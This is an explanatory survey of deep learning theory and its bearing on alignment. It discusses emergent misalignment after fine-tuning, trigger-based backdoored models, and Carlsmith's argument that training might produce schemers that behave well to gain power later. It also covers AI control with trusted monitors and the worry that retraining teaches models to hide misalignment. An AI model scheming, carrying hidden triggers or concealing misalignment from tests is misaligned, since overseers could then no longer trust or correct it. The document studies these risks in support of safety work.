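Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that the effect is ordinary generalization from similar examples. Before fine-tuning each model, they ran it on the fine-tuning prompts and averaged its internal activity. Then they measured how far 822 other prompts were from that average. The closer a prompt was, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. This correlation overstates how well distance predicts a single answer, because they averaged the scores in groups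 of up to 20 prompts and chose the layer with the best correlation. Still, the pattern appeared in many layers and was almost absent before fine-tuning.

They also found that rewriting medical advice as code, or insecure code as advice, cut the misalignment rate by about half on average. They found no single internal direction for misalignment. In one model trained on bad medical advice, removing its own misalignment direction lowered the rate from 4.5 to 1.3 percent, while removing the direction found in an insecure-code model raised it to 15.3 percent.

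Li and colleagues conclude that a general evil persona cannot fully explain emergent misalignment, because models instructed to act evil do not show the same dependence on distance. This is convincing evidence against a complete switch of character, but fine-tuning could still make a persona more likely in some contexts than in others. That would also fit the experiments in which Wang's group increased and decreased misalignment.

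Other results cast doubt on how general the effect is. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code. Only two became misaligned with both random seeds they tried, and each had more than 200 billion weights. Large size is not strictly required, because Turner and colleagues produced the effect in a model with half a billion weights using other datasets. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that misaligned models seemed to recover almost instantly when trained on good examples, largely because the good and bad examples differed in length.

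*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) points out that the explanations make competing predictions, but nobody can yet test them against each other because each is based on a different mix of models, data and training methods. The paper's benchmark uses 3,202 test items to score eight behaviours separately, including deception and sycophancy. Models with nearly the same overall misalignment rate often differed in which behaviours had changed.

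### Forecasting a new case

An explanation would be more convincing if it let us identify harmful datasets before training on them. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests this kind of prediction directly with a benchmark of more than 5,000 questions. Given a model, a dataset and a type of failure, a forecaster must estimate the probability that fine-tuning on the dataset will make that failure clearly more common.

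Chen and colleagues scored forecasters partly by AUROC, the probability that a case where the failure appeared gets a higher forecast than a case where it did not. Guessing scores 0.5. Leading language models scored between 0.48 and 0.65 when simply asked for a forecast. The group's own system scored 0.801 on models and datasets it had not seen. In this system, a language model reads the dataset and rates how strongly it encourages each kind of misbehaviour, and a simple formula combines the ratings with past failure rates. The formula relies almost entirely on the highest of these ratings, an idea the group took from the persona account.

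The system predicted the failure in advance, but it was only modestly better than a constant forecast. The failure appeared in about 22 percent of test cases, and forecasting 22 percent every time would give an average squared error of about 0.17, compared with the system's 0.134. The predictions were for answers to multiple-choice questions, and it was unclear whether using the system's signals to clean training data helped in open-ended conversations.

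Like a scaling law, the system extends a pattern from earlier training runs. It could not have predicted emergent misalignment before anyone had seen it, because it needed examples to learn from. Similarly, the distance measure can predict which questions will get the worst answers only after we know that the dataset causes misalignment. So the explanations have begun to help with new cases of a known effect, but none has yet predicted a new kind of effect.

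### What average loss leaves out

This case suggests that alignment needs three things from a theory. First, the theory should predict how a model will behave on inputs unlike its training data. GPT-4o learned its coding task well, and a low test loss on new coding tasks would have looked like success. A compression bound would not have helped either, because it would cover only new coding tasks, not the model's answers to a bored user.

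A theory also has to identify which solution training will select when several fit the data. Schreiber and Goldstein give an example from DeepSeek-V3.1, a model with 671 billion weights. In one run, it had learned 93 percent of the coding task by step 8 and showed no significant misalignment. By the end of training, at about step 40, it was badly misaligned outside the task, although its skill at the task had barely changed. Loss forecasts and bounds on the generalization gap would hardly distinguish the model at step 8 from the final one.

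Finally, alignment needs upper bounds on the rate of rare failures. If a model does something disastrous once in a million conversations, its average score hardly changes, but a billion conversations would contain about a thousand disasters. If n random tests find no failures, we can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n, so ruling out a rate of one in a million takes about three million tests. This bound holds only if the tests resemble real use. Betley's group trained models that became misaligned only when a message contained a particular trigger, and tests without the trigger would not find the problem.

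### Counting deceptive goals

An older dispute is mainly about which solution training selects. In the 2023 report *Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked whether training might produce a "schemer", a model that behaves well during training to gain power later. One argument that it might is based on the number of possible goals. A model that wants what its trainers reward needs a fairly specific goal, while a schemer could have almost any long-term goal, because behaving well for now would serve nearly all of them. If many more goals lead to scheming, training seems likely to find one of them. Carlsmith weighed this against other considerations, such as the extra reasoning a schemer has to do, and put the probability of scheming at about 25 percent for advanced, goal-directed models trained by ordinary methods.

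Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in 2024 that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks cannot generalize. There are 10^10,000 ways to assign ten classes to the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, and nearly all of them get about 90 percent of the images wrong. A network that fits the training set perfectly could in principle produce any of these assignments on the test set. Yet the small Inception network got only 14.25 percent wrong. Counting the possibilities as if they were equally likely therefore gives the wrong answer in a case we can check.

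The objection defeats the simple count, but not every version of the argument. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, answered that one should count ways of setting up the network rather than the functions it could compute, which gives simple solutions more weight. That is reasonable, but the conclusion then depends on whether scheming is simple for a network to represent and easy for training to reach, which neither side had measured. Soligo's comparison of narrow and general misalignment suggests one could start by building both kinds of model and checking which one training favours. A schemer would be harder to study this way, since it is supposed to look the same as an honest model during training.

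### Singular learning theory

Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, addresses this question of selection. It describes Bayesian learning, which gives each setting of the weights a probability according to how well it fits the data. With n examples, the learner favours the region of weights with the smallest value of

F ≈ nL + λ ln n

Here L is the lowest average training loss in the region. The learning coefficient λ is small if many nearby settings of the weights do almost equally well, so it measures how complex the solution is.

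Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.10 and a λ of 50, and a complex one has a loss of 0.09 and a λ of 100. With 10,000 examples, F is about 1,460 for the simple solution and 1,820 for the complex one, so the learner favours the simple one. With 100,000 examples, the values are about 10,580 and 10,150, so it favours the complex one. If two solutions fit equally well, the learner favours the one with the smaller λ, however differently they behave on other inputs.

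Simon Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argued in *You Are What You Eat* (2025) that alignment needs a theory of this kind, because developers steer models through data without knowing what internal structure the data will produce. Some small-scale experiments support the idea. In 2025, Liam Carroll and colleagues trained transformers on regression problems and saw them adopt a general method first, then switch to one specialized for the training problems. Measurements of λ fitted the predicted trade-off between loss and complexity. Garrett Baker and colleagues then measured how parts of a 3-million-weight language model respond to small changes in the data, and could identify known circuits this way.

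These results concern small models, and developers train with SGD or Adam, which may not reach the same solutions as a Bayesian learner. The theory gives a precise answer to the selection question, but nobody has used it to predict a case like emergent misalignment.

### Estimating failures without sampling

The Alignment Research Center works on rare failures by trying to estimate a network's behaviour from its weights instead of running it on many inputs. For example, suppose a neuron outputs max(0, z), where z is a sum of many small terms and roughly follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Its average output is then 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Sampling would take about 340,000 random inputs to get a typical error of 0.001. Assuming a normal distribution also gives a probability of about 3 in 10 million that z exceeds 5. But a sum can look normal near its average and still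 behave differently at the extremes, where the rare failures are.

In 2024 Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton tested several methods for estimating the probability that small transformers produce outputs too rare to find by ordinary sampling. Methods that extrapolated from the network's internal activity beat ordinary sampling, but methods that searched for inputs likely to produce the rare output did better. In 2025 the center adopted the more specific goal of matching or beating sampling at estimating a network's average output with the same amount of computation.

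Progress on trained networks has been slow. In early 2026 the center released AlgZoo, a collection of tiny networks trained on simple algorithmic tasks. The largest one that its researchers thought they more or less fully understood had 32 weights. Despite substantial effort, they had not managed to explain another with 432. The approach addresses the right question about rare failures, but it is very far from answering it for a language model, and it is meant to produce estimates rather than guarantees.

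### Proving that a system is safe

David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed a stricter standard in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). It requires a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the AI system meets the specification within that model.

Proofs of this kind exist for small networks whose correct behavior is easy to specify. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved properties of networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, each with 300 hidden neurons. Engineers can state exactly what these networks should advise when another aircraft approaches from a given direction. Compact proofs about networks that perform modular addition also depend on the task having a known right answer.

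It is much harder to state what would have counted as safe for Betley's model. A rule against recommending hitmen would not cover the advice about expired pills, and a rule against all harmful advice needs a definition of harm that covers every conversation. Faster theorem provers would not solve this problem. The proposal looks more promising for limited systems, such as a controller for a power grid, than for a general assistant. Even for limited systems, the proof is only as reliable as the model of the world it relies on.

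### Testing without a theory

Some researchers think alignment can advance without any of these theories, by finding failures through tests and fixing them. Emergent misalignment is good evidence for this view. Researchers found it by testing, and Wang and colleagues removed nearly all of it from a misaligned GPT-4o with fewer than 150 examples of secure code. Schreiber and Goldstein could usually avoid it by stopping training early, with little loss in task performance. Betley's group had doubted that early stopping would work, because in its own runs the model kept improving at the task after misalignment appeared.

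Research on AI control takes this further. In 2023, Ryan Greenblatt, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues assumed that a capable model might be working against its users and tested ways to catch it, such as having a weaker but trusted model check its code. These safeguards do not require anyone to know what goals the model has or why training produced them.

But Chen and colleagues warn that a developer who keeps retraining a model after failed tests may end up fitting it to the tests, or even teaching it to hide its misalignment. Wang's group saw a milder version of this problem when 5 percent of the training data was bad. The toxic persona feature was already more active, although the misalignment score was still zero. Their internal measurement gave an earlier warning than the behavioural test, but they knew which feature to watch only because they had already studied models that failed.

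A partial theory could still make testing more efficient. If harmful answers are most common on questions similar to the fine-tuning data, as Li and colleagues found, testers can start with those questions and find common failures sooner. They would need other methods to find failures that depend on a hidden trigger.

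## The proposal for a mechanics of learning

Alignment researchers need a theory that covers more than one aspect of training. In April 2026, Simon and thirteen colleagues argued that existing pieces of theory are starting to form a single science, which they call learning mechanics by analogy with classical and statistical mechanics. In their comparison, a network's weights move through the space of possible weights as an object moves through physical space. The forces come from interactions among the weights, the data, the task and the learning rule, and gradients transmit them as fields do in physics. The group includes Arthur Jacot, Jeremy Cohen and Mason Kamb, who led the original work on the neural tangent kernel, the edge of stability and the theory of generated images, respectively, so it is partly arguing for its own research.

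### What the seven goals rule out

The group sets seven goals for the theory. The requirements in this table are theirs, while the examples of what would fall short are only illustrations:

| Goal | Requirement | What would fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamental | Start from the rules of training, and eventually explain any assumption made along the way | A scaling law that nobody has derived |
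| Mathematical | Make unambiguous quantitative statements | The bare claim that bad training data strengthens a malicious persona |
| Predictive | Make claims that simple, repeatable measurements support | A theorem about infinitely wide networks that nobody has checked on real ones |
| Comprehensive | Cover training, internal representations and final weights in one picture | A formula that forecasts only the loss |
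| Intuitive | Be simple and make deep learning less mysterious | A correct proof that teaches its readers nothing |
| Useful | Reduce hyperparameter tuning, guide the design of datasets and support safety work | An accurate equation that helps nobody train or check a network |
| Humble | State where the theory stops working | A formula with no stated range |

None of the goals requires a guarantee, which fits poorly with the hope that the theory will support safety work. A theory that predicts average behavior well could meet all seven goals and still put no limit on rare disasters.

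### Five kinds of evidence

Simon and colleagues give five reasons to think that such a theory is emerging:

1. Some simplified networks have exact mathematical solutions.
2. Networks become easier to analyze in limits such as infinite width, and the results can still be informative about real networks.
3. Simple formulas describe aggregate measurements such as the test loss and the sharpness.
4. Theorists can untangle some hyperparameters, and have found, for example, that doubling both the learning rate and the batch size while halving the number of steps often leaves the path of SGD nearly unchanged.
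5. Networks with different designs and training data often behave alike.

The best-known exact solution comes from Andrew Saxe and colleagues, who in 2014 studied networks with several layers but no activation functions. In the smallest case, the network multiplies its input by one weight and then by another, and has to learn to multiply by s. If the weights start out equal and training takes very small steps on the loss ½(s − u)², the product of the weights, u, follows

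du/dt = 2u(s − u)

The product grows slowly while it is small, then quickly, then levels off at s. Suppose a larger network learns two such multiplications independently, one with s = 2 and one with s = 1, and both products start at 0.001. When the first product reaches half its target, at t = 1.9, the second has reached only 4 percent of its own. The network therefore almost finishes learning the stronger pattern before making much progress on the weaker one.

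This is a good example of what the group wants because it starts from the training rule and gives exact times that anyone can check. But the full solution requires uncorrelated inputs and specially chosen starting weights. Ordinary networks also tend to learn simple functions before complex ones, but the resemblance is only qualitative.

### Physics, biology and psychology

Simon and colleagues expect researchers to study networks at three levels. Learning mechanics would be the physics, mechanistic interpretability the biology, and the study of a model's capabilities, personality and goals the psychology. In emergent misalignment, for example, psychology would study the model's advice to look for expired pills, and biology would study the "toxic persona" feature. Physics would have to explain why training reached a generally malicious solution instead of a narrow one.

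Proponents of learning mechanics hope that it and interpretability will help each other, as physics and biology do. Interpretability researchers often assume that each feature corresponds to a direction in a network's internal activity, and that only a few features are active at once. Learning mechanics could derive these assumptions from the training process, or show when they fail. Interpretability in turn provides findings for learning mechanics to explain, such as the waves in networks that do modular addition, which theorists later derived in part.

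Modular addition is still an unusually favorable case, and the plan depends on interpretability, the "biology" of deep learning, to connect training dynamics with behavior. The interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both moved away from seeking complete accounts of mechanisms. If nobody else produces such accounts, a successful physics of learning may explain little about what a chatbot will do.

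The monograph *From Approximation to Emergence* instead describes the field as a family of partially overlapping explanatory programs, which is more accurate today. Simon's group predicts that the study of training will connect these programs. It has a good argument for this, because theories based on simplicity or compression still have to explain how training finds simple or compressible solutions.

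### Are real networks rough copies of infinite ones?

Much of this work relies on the discretization hypothesis, which may apply to depth, learning rate, batch size and the amount of data as well as to width. If so, finite values of these quantities save computation, memory or data but generally make the network worse. The hypothesis would be false if finite size had a general benefit that nothing else could provide.

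The possible benefit of a large learning rate does not require large steps, so the learning rate need not be a counterexample. Gradient flow, the limit of infinitely small steps, often enters much sharper regions of the loss than ordinary training does, and avoiding those regions may help a network generalize. The central flow avoids them with a smooth equation that includes a penalty on sharpness.

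The hypothesis survives this test, but the test also shows how hard the hypothesis is to refute. Whenever a finite size helps, theorists can try to add its effect to the infinite model by hand. To make the hypothesis easier to refute, supporters would have to say in advance which additions are allowed. Simon's group acknowledges that nobody has yet made the hypothesis precise.

A finite network can also have more than one infinite limit. In many modern networks, each layer adds a correction to a running total. If the corrections in a 100-layer network all point the same way, each must be about 1/100 in size to keep the total near 1. If they point in random directions, they partly cancel, and each can be about 1/10. As the number of layers grows, the total changes smoothly from layer to layer under the first scaling and wanders randomly under the second. Transformers scaled in these two ways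 learn qualitatively different solutions, and it is not yet clear which limit is more important.

### Retrodiction and usefulness

The LessWrong essay *Quick Paper Review* finds the group's case that there will be some theory stronger than its case that the theory will be broad or useful, but finds neither convincing. One objection is that theorists have mostly used learning mechanics to explain effects that experiments had already revealed.

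The charge of retrodiction fairly describes much of the work, including the explanation of why sharpness levels off at 2/η, but not all of it. The central flow predicts the size of the swings at the edge of stability, and Kamb's theory predicts the pixels of new images, without having these results built in. µP predicts a good learning rate for a large model before anyone trains it. Still, the goal of being predictive is too weak to answer the objection, because repeatable measurements can support a retrodiction just as well. Elsewhere, the group asks for falsifiable predictions, which is closer to what the critic wants.

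The essay also argues that the program has had few practical successes. Simon and colleagues point to scaling laws, hyperparameter transfer, data attribution and several theoretically motivated optimizers. Some of these are weak examples, because developers fit scaling laws to data without deriving them, and the group itself lists as an open question why Adam and Muon, a newer optimizer, train language models better than SGD.

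That leaves µP as the clearest success, and the essay points out that much of it can be derived from a simple toy model. It also reports that engineers said academic theory of this kind was not useful for language models. This evidence is anecdotal, and several developers do use variants of µP. A stronger point is that toy models of superposition, with far simpler mathematics, led to the sparse autoencoders that at least one leading laboratory uses in production.

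*Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)* partly retracts the criticism made a few days earlier. The author had thought of µP as the work of one brilliant person, Greg Yang, but then learned how much it owed to earlier research at Google Brain on how signals travel through networks with random weights. According to the follow-up, this line of research made cumulative progress and produced falsifiable predictions that came true in practice. That makes µP better evidence for an emerging science than an isolated trick would be, though it is still only one clear application. The author also agrees with a commenter that µP by itself has little relevance to safety.

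The essay's broadest objection is that learning mechanics does not try to find the algorithm that any particular network has learned. It could therefore achieve all its aims and still not be a theory of deep learning as a whole. Simon's group openly leaves finding these algorithms to interpretability, so the objection applies more to the paper's title than to its research plan. But auditing a particular model is one of the main things safety researchers want to do, and learning mechanics could help them only indirectly.

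A more general objection is that decades of work have produced no theory. The group replies that successful deep networks are recent, that more people now study them, and that major sciences usually take decades to develop. This is a reason for patience, but people in a field that was making no progress could say the same. The group has a stronger answer to the objection that language models are too complicated, because µP helps to train them without explaining anything about language. The group also agrees that a theory of data is needed, but says that a theory of learning is needed too.

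### Learning theory by AI

Another objection is that AI will understand itself before people do, so people have little reason to try. Simon's group replies that theory is already useful, that breakthroughs will more likely come from people working with AI than from AI alone, and that overseeing AI requires a theory people can understand. *Quick Paper Review* calls this the group's weakest answer, largely because its author disagrees about how useful theory is now.

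AI systems have since proved new results in learning theory. *On Learning-Curve Monotonicity for Maximum Likelihood Estimators* (Sellke, 2025) proves that in certain cases maximum likelihood estimation, which chooses the parameters that make the data most probable, improves on average with more data. More data doesn't always improve a model, as double descent shows. Variants of GPT-5.2 Pro derived all the results. People asked for further results, then checked and transcribed the proofs, but supplied no proof strategies. OpenAI describes the work as helping to resolve an open research problem.

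In *Relatively Smart II* (2026), people did more of the work. They chose the main questions and definitions, and asked GPT-5.6 Pro to prove one of the theorems. The model first found a weaker bound, then removed an unnecessary logarithmic factor after further exchanges. Several of its suggestions for another result contained serious mistakes, which the human authors corrected. They also rederived and wrote out everything the model contributed. The new results in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Lupsasca and colleagues, 2025) also include one on a problem from COLT, a learning theory conference.

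*Relatively Smart II* fits the group's expectation that people and AI will make progress together. Sellke's paper fits it less well, since the people involved contributed no mathematical ideas. Both papers belong to classical learning theory, where researchers can state a question exactly and settle it with a proof. In a theory of deep networks, they also have to decide which quantities matter and which approximations to make, and then test those choices.

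That may keep people involved for longer. But Simon's group is optimistic about deep learning theory partly because experiments are cheap and quick and researchers can measure every weight. These features also make the field unusually easy to automate, since an AI system can run thousands of small training experiments without a laboratory. The group's reasons for expecting a theory therefore weaken its argument that people will be needed to find it.

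### A correct theory that nobody can follow

Mathematicians already have important results whose proofs they cannot follow. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. The proof was made with the company's model Claude and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the argument would fill about 60,000 pages and that Alpöge released no explanation in ordinary language. The Mathlib Initiative and the organization behind Lean confirmed that the proof is correct.

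The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof should also be intelligible, so that mathematicians can share its ideas. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) quotes the mathematician Bill Thurston's similar view that mathematics produces understanding as well as theorems. The mathematician Benjamin Friedman writes in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that believing a result because Lean has verified it is basically an appeal to authority.

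The same problem could arise in deep learning theory, which researchers have begun to write partly in Lean. *Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory* (2026), for example, cites a Lean version of an error bound based on Rademacher complexity. Suppose an AI system found a formula for the scaling exponent of any dataset and proved it in 60,000 unreadable pages. If the formula were short, people could still use it and test it on new training runs. It could be fundamental, mathematical, predictive and useful, but it would not be intuitive, because nobody would know why it was true.

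If the formula were millions of lines long, people could inspect it but not understand it, as with the weights of a trained network. In *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, Letovsky (2026) makes a related comparison between proofs and computer programs and hopes that research on how people understand programs will help with proofs.

Intuition also has practical value. The short derivation of µP makes it obvious that the rule depends on an assumption about how well each update lines up with the inputs. Kosson and colleagues could therefore measure this alignment, and they found that the assumption soon fails in real training. A Lean proof also has to state its assumptions exactly, but checking the proof does not show whether real networks satisfy them. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) adds that AI-written Lean code needs further tests before anyone relies on it, and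 that in many cases nobody has done them systematically.

This is why the need for oversight is the best part of the group's reply. If an AI system produced a proof that its successor was safe, Lean could check the reasoning, but people would still have to decide whether the theorem used the right definition of "safe" and whether its assumptions described the real system. They would have to understand the definitions and assumptions, though perhaps not every step of the proof. But they would not have to discover the theory, and an AI system that could find it might also be able to explain it.

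## How to judge rival theories against each other

People deciding whether to rely on a theory usually have several to choose from. This table compares the ten cases, with separate rows for the two infinite-width limits because their records differ so much.

| Case | Guarantee | Advance prediction | Mechanism | Breadth | Realism of assumptions | Practical use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compression bounds | Yes | No | No | Any network with a short code | High, if examples are independent | Little beyond a held-out test |
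| Neural tangent kernel | Only near the infinite limit | Yes, where features barely change | No | Many architectures | Low for training from scratch | Some, in data attribution |
| µP | No | Yes, for good learning rates | No | Many architectures | Mixed | High |
| Scaling laws | No | Yes, for the final loss | No | Wide, but each recipe needs a new fit | Few assumptions to check | High |
| Central flow | No | Yes, for the path of the weights | No | Small networks, full-batch training | Fair | Little so far |
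| Circuits for modular addition | Yes, for some tiny networks | Little | Yes | One kind of task | High | Little |
| Theories of data | No | Nearly | No | Two text datasets, small images | Fair | None yet |
| Accounts of grokking | No | Yes, for ungrokking | Partial | Mostly small artificial tasks | Disputed | Little |
| Generalization measures | Weak, for those that come from bounds | Better than chance on average | No | Unreliable across settings | Varies | Little |
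| Persona account of emergent misalignment | No | Modest | Partial | Several models | Fair | Some, as an early warning |
| Learning mechanics | Not a goal | Through its parts | Left to interpretability | Very wide in aim | Varies | Mainly µP |

In the table, compression bounds get a "no" for advance prediction because computing one requires a trained network. The central flow gets a "yes" because it has no constants fitted to the run, but computing it takes longer than training, so the prediction can test the theory but doesn't save time. Circuits get a "yes" for guarantees because of compact proofs, which exist only for tiny networks on tasks with a known right answer. µP can do better on use than on realism because a rule can work for reasons other than the ones used to derive it. Learning mechanics is a research program, so its entries mostly reflect theories in other rows.

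No row is best in every column, and people don't agree on how to weight the columns to get a total score. A developer choosing a learning rate would put µP first, but it wouldn't help an auditor who wants to know how a network reaches its answers.

### Five criteria and no ranking

In *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*, the historian of science Thomas Kuhn argues that scientists share criteria for choosing theories, but that these criteria cannot determine the choice. By his five criteria, a theory should be accurate, consistent with itself and with related accepted theories, broad in scope, simple, and fruitful, meaning that it leads to new findings.

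The criteria are imprecise and often conflict. Even accuracy alone can favor different theories on different facts. The oxygen theory of burning explained the weights of substances in chemical reactions, which chemists had hardly tried to explain with the older phlogiston theory. But only the phlogiston theory explained why metals resemble each other much more than their ores do. A chemist choosing by accuracy first had to decide which facts mattered more.

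Kuhn's criteria organize the comparison between two accounts of grokking well, but they don't decide it. The efficiency account predicted ungrokking, which the lazy-to-rich account gives no obvious reason to expect. The lazy-to-rich account covers networks that grok without weight decay, which the efficiency account can explain only with an untested assumption. The lazy-to-rich account also has slightly broader scope, because the distinction between lazy and rich training helps explain why very wide networks can lose accuracy. Both accounts are simple, and both have been fruitful. The efficiency account led to the discovery of ungrokking, and the lazy-to-rich account led to a way to lengthen or remove the delay in generalization.

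Simplicity also has more than one meaning. Finding a planet's position took about as much arithmetic in Copernicus's system as in Ptolemy's, but Copernicus needed only one circle per planet to explain the rough pattern of its motion, while Ptolemy needed two. The central flow takes more arithmetic than the training run it describes, but it replaces thousands of chaotic swings with one penalty on sharpness. This makes training easier to understand, though someone who only wants the final weights could get them with less arithmetic by rerunning the training.

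*Epistemic Virtues and Epistemic Values* objects to calling such criteria "values", because the word suggests that people choose them freely. Two people can hold opposite values without either being wrong, but if they contradict each other about a fact, at least one of them is wrong. Deep learning theory has both kinds of dispute. The choice between studying circuits and studying loss curves depends partly on what one wants to know, while whether the Chinchilla formula becomes less accurate outside its fitted range is a question of fact.

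### Predicting new facts or patching old ones

The philosopher Imre Lakatos wanted a firmer standard. In the talk *Science and Pseudoscience*, Lakatos (1973) complained that Kuhn's view leaves no difference between scientific progress and decay. Kuhn rejected this reading as a total misunderstanding.

Lakatos (1970), in *Science as Successful Prediction*, proposes judging a series of theories instead of a single one. Researchers who meet a contrary result usually keep their central ideas and change some auxiliary assumption. The series is progressive if the changed theories also make unexpected predictions and some of these come true. It is degenerating if the changes only accommodate the contrary results. Newton's theory passed this test when Edmond Halley used it to correctly predict that a comet would return in 72 years.

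This standard can be used to judge between infinite-width theory and the information bottleneck, which both met contrary results. Infinite-width theory's central idea is that real networks approximate infinite ones. When theorists found that the kernel limit had no feature learning, they kept that idea and changed the scaling. The change was more than a patch because it also implied that a good learning rate for a narrow network would suit a wide one, which experiments confirmed.

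According to the information bottleneck theory, networks generalize by discarding information about their inputs. Critics found no phase of training in which ReLU networks did this. The theory's proponents disputed the measurements, and later work gave their objection some support. But the dispute produced no new prediction comparable to infinite-width theory's prediction of hyperparameter transfer, so infinite-width theory does better by Lakatos's standard.

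Later evidence can reverse such verdicts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* describes a paper, written with Lakatos's help, that judged environmental explanations of group differences in IQ scores to be degenerating. Thirteen years later, researchers found large differences in scores between generations of the same families, which heredity could not explain. Lakatos did recommend patience with young programs, which may need decades to produce results.

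The philosopher Paul Feyerabend argued that this patience creates a dilemma. If the standard requires scientists to abandon degenerating programs, they will abandon some that would have recovered. If it doesn't, it hardly differs from letting everyone do as they like. Lakatos replied that the standard is for appraising programs, not for deciding which to pursue. This makes it less useful to a funder, but people can still use it to compare what two programs have achieved so far.

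Scaling laws also do poorly by Lakatos's standard. He denies that empirical generalizations are progress, because going from "this swan is white" to "all swans are white" can only lead to more white swans. OpenAI's GPT-4 forecast would earn little credit, since it was another point on a fitted curve. The Chinchilla experiment does better because its prediction went against an earlier scaling law, which had recommended larger models and less data. Anyone paying for a large training run would still value both forecasts, so his standard cannot replace the column for practical use.

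A theory can also get credit for explaining facts that were already known. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lakatos later accepted Elie Zahar's amendment, which counts such an explanation as a novel prediction if no rival predicts the fact and the research program's central ideas were not designed to explain it. General relativity therefore gets credit for explaining a shift in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for nearly a century.

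By the same reasoning, the lazy-to-rich account deserves some credit for explaining grokking, because the distinction between lazy and rich training predates the discovery of grokking. Varma and colleagues designed the efficiency account to explain grokking, so it deserves credit for predicting ungrokking instead.

### What a theory gives up

Perhaps no theory can do well in every column. In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, Levins (1966) argues that ecologists who tried to include everything in one model might need a hundred simultaneous equations with hundreds of parameters. They could not measure all the parameters or solve the equations, and even if they had a solution, it would mean nothing to them.

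The first two obstacles are much smaller in deep learning, where researchers can measure every weight and rerun the training on a computer. But the third is as serious as it is in ecology. A full rerun produces millions of numbers that nobody understands, so theorists still have to simplify.

Levins argues that modelers cannot maximize generality, realism and precision together, and describes three strategies. Fishery biologists give up generality to make exact predictions about particular populations. Physicists who move into biology tend to give up realism, much as they ignore friction in mechanics, and hope that the errors will be small or cancel. Levins preferred to give up precision and make qualitative predictions, such as that one kind of environment will favor more specialized species than another.

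Some theories of deep learning do well on two of the three criteria of realism, precision and generality but fall short on the third. The clock algorithm account is realistic and precise but covers few networks. The kernel limit is general and precise but unrealistic about features. The informal version of coherent gradients is fairly general and realistic but imprecise. It implies that networks learn shared features faster than private ones, but it doesn't give the size of the generalization gap.

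Levins's scheme explains how the kernel limit and µP differ, but it does not establish which is better. µP is more realistic because it allows features to change during training. The kernel limit is more precise because theorists can solve its equations to calculate the network's outputs, while µP mainly shows how to scale the settings. Levins (1993) adds in *A Response to Orzack and Sober* that realism depends on the question, so models cannot be ranked by realism once and for all. For example, the kernel limit is realistic enough for fine-tuning that barely changes the features, but not for training from scratch.

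Levins was responding to the biologist Steven Orzack and the philosopher Elliott Sober, who had argued that some changes to a model improve all three qualities. He agreed, but only for models with room to improve. Once a model reaches the limit of what is possible, gaining more of one quality means losing some of another. A theory's supporters can therefore blame a trade-off for its weaknesses only if no available rival does better on all three.

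*Complex Systems, Trade-Offs, and Theoretical Population Biology* (2022) also defends Levins, and traces the argument to the complexity of living systems and the limits of the people who study them. The trade-off may therefore be milder in deep learning, where experiments are easier to run, but nobody has shown how much of one goal a theory there must give up to gain more of another.

### Real rivals and apparent ones

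Many theories of deep learning only seem to compete. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, suggests classifying explanations by what they explain and what they use to explain it. Circuit analysis explains a network's outputs using its internals, while the central flow explains the path of the weights using the loss and the optimizer. Both can be right about the same network, so evidence for one is not evidence against the other.

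A compression bound and a circuit can complement each other. Nanda's network trained on about 3,831 pairs of numbers, and five frequencies and their weights largely describe how it adds. Naming five of the 56 possible frequencies takes about 29 bits, and storing their weights at 8 bits each takes 40 more. If someone had fixed this family of formulas before seeing the data, the bound would limit the simplified network's error to about 8 percent, with 95 percent confidence. The circuit gives a stronger result, because with positive weights the formula gives the right answer the highest score for every pair, so the simplified network never makes a mistake.

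Räz also points out that the same question can involve different contrasts. We might ask why a network generalizes when trained on true labels but not when trained on random ones. Only the labels differ between the two runs, so the answer has to involve the data. Or we might ask why training finds a network that generalizes, when other networks fit the same examples but don't generalize. That answer has to involve the learner. Theorists of data and theorists of training sometimes disagree because they have different contrasts in mind.

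The derivations of scaling exponents are rivals when they concern the same learning curve. For TinyStories, the theory based on context length predicted the exponent from two measured statistics. The theories based on dimensions and on skills can also match the exponent if someone chooses the number of dimensions or the frequency of skills to fit the curve. To predict the exponent instead, their supporters would have to measure those quantities independently of the curve and then calculate the exponent from them.

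All three derivations produce a power law. Levins argued that if models with different simplifications lead to the same result, the result probably does not depend on any one simplification. In his words, "our truth is the intersection of independent lies." This makes it less surprising that power laws are so common.

Agreement between models is weaker evidence when they share a doubtful assumption. Infinite-width theory and the short single-layer calculation both lead to µP's learning rate for Adam, but they rely on the same assumption about alignment, which Kosson and colleagues found soon fails.

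### Five rules and their exceptions

The cases suggest five rules for comparing theories: state the question, fix the prediction beforehand, count the fitted constants, beat a simple baseline, and state where the theory should fail. Each rule has a good argument for it and at least one serious objection against it.

Stating the question prevents arguments over theories that could both be true. But questions change as a field develops, and Levins observes that scientists usually outgrow a model when they lose interest in the problem it was built for. They may also find a new use for it. Theorists developed the neural tangent kernel to explain training, and others now use it to trace outputs back to training examples. So each comparison should state its own question, which need not be the one the theories were built to answer.

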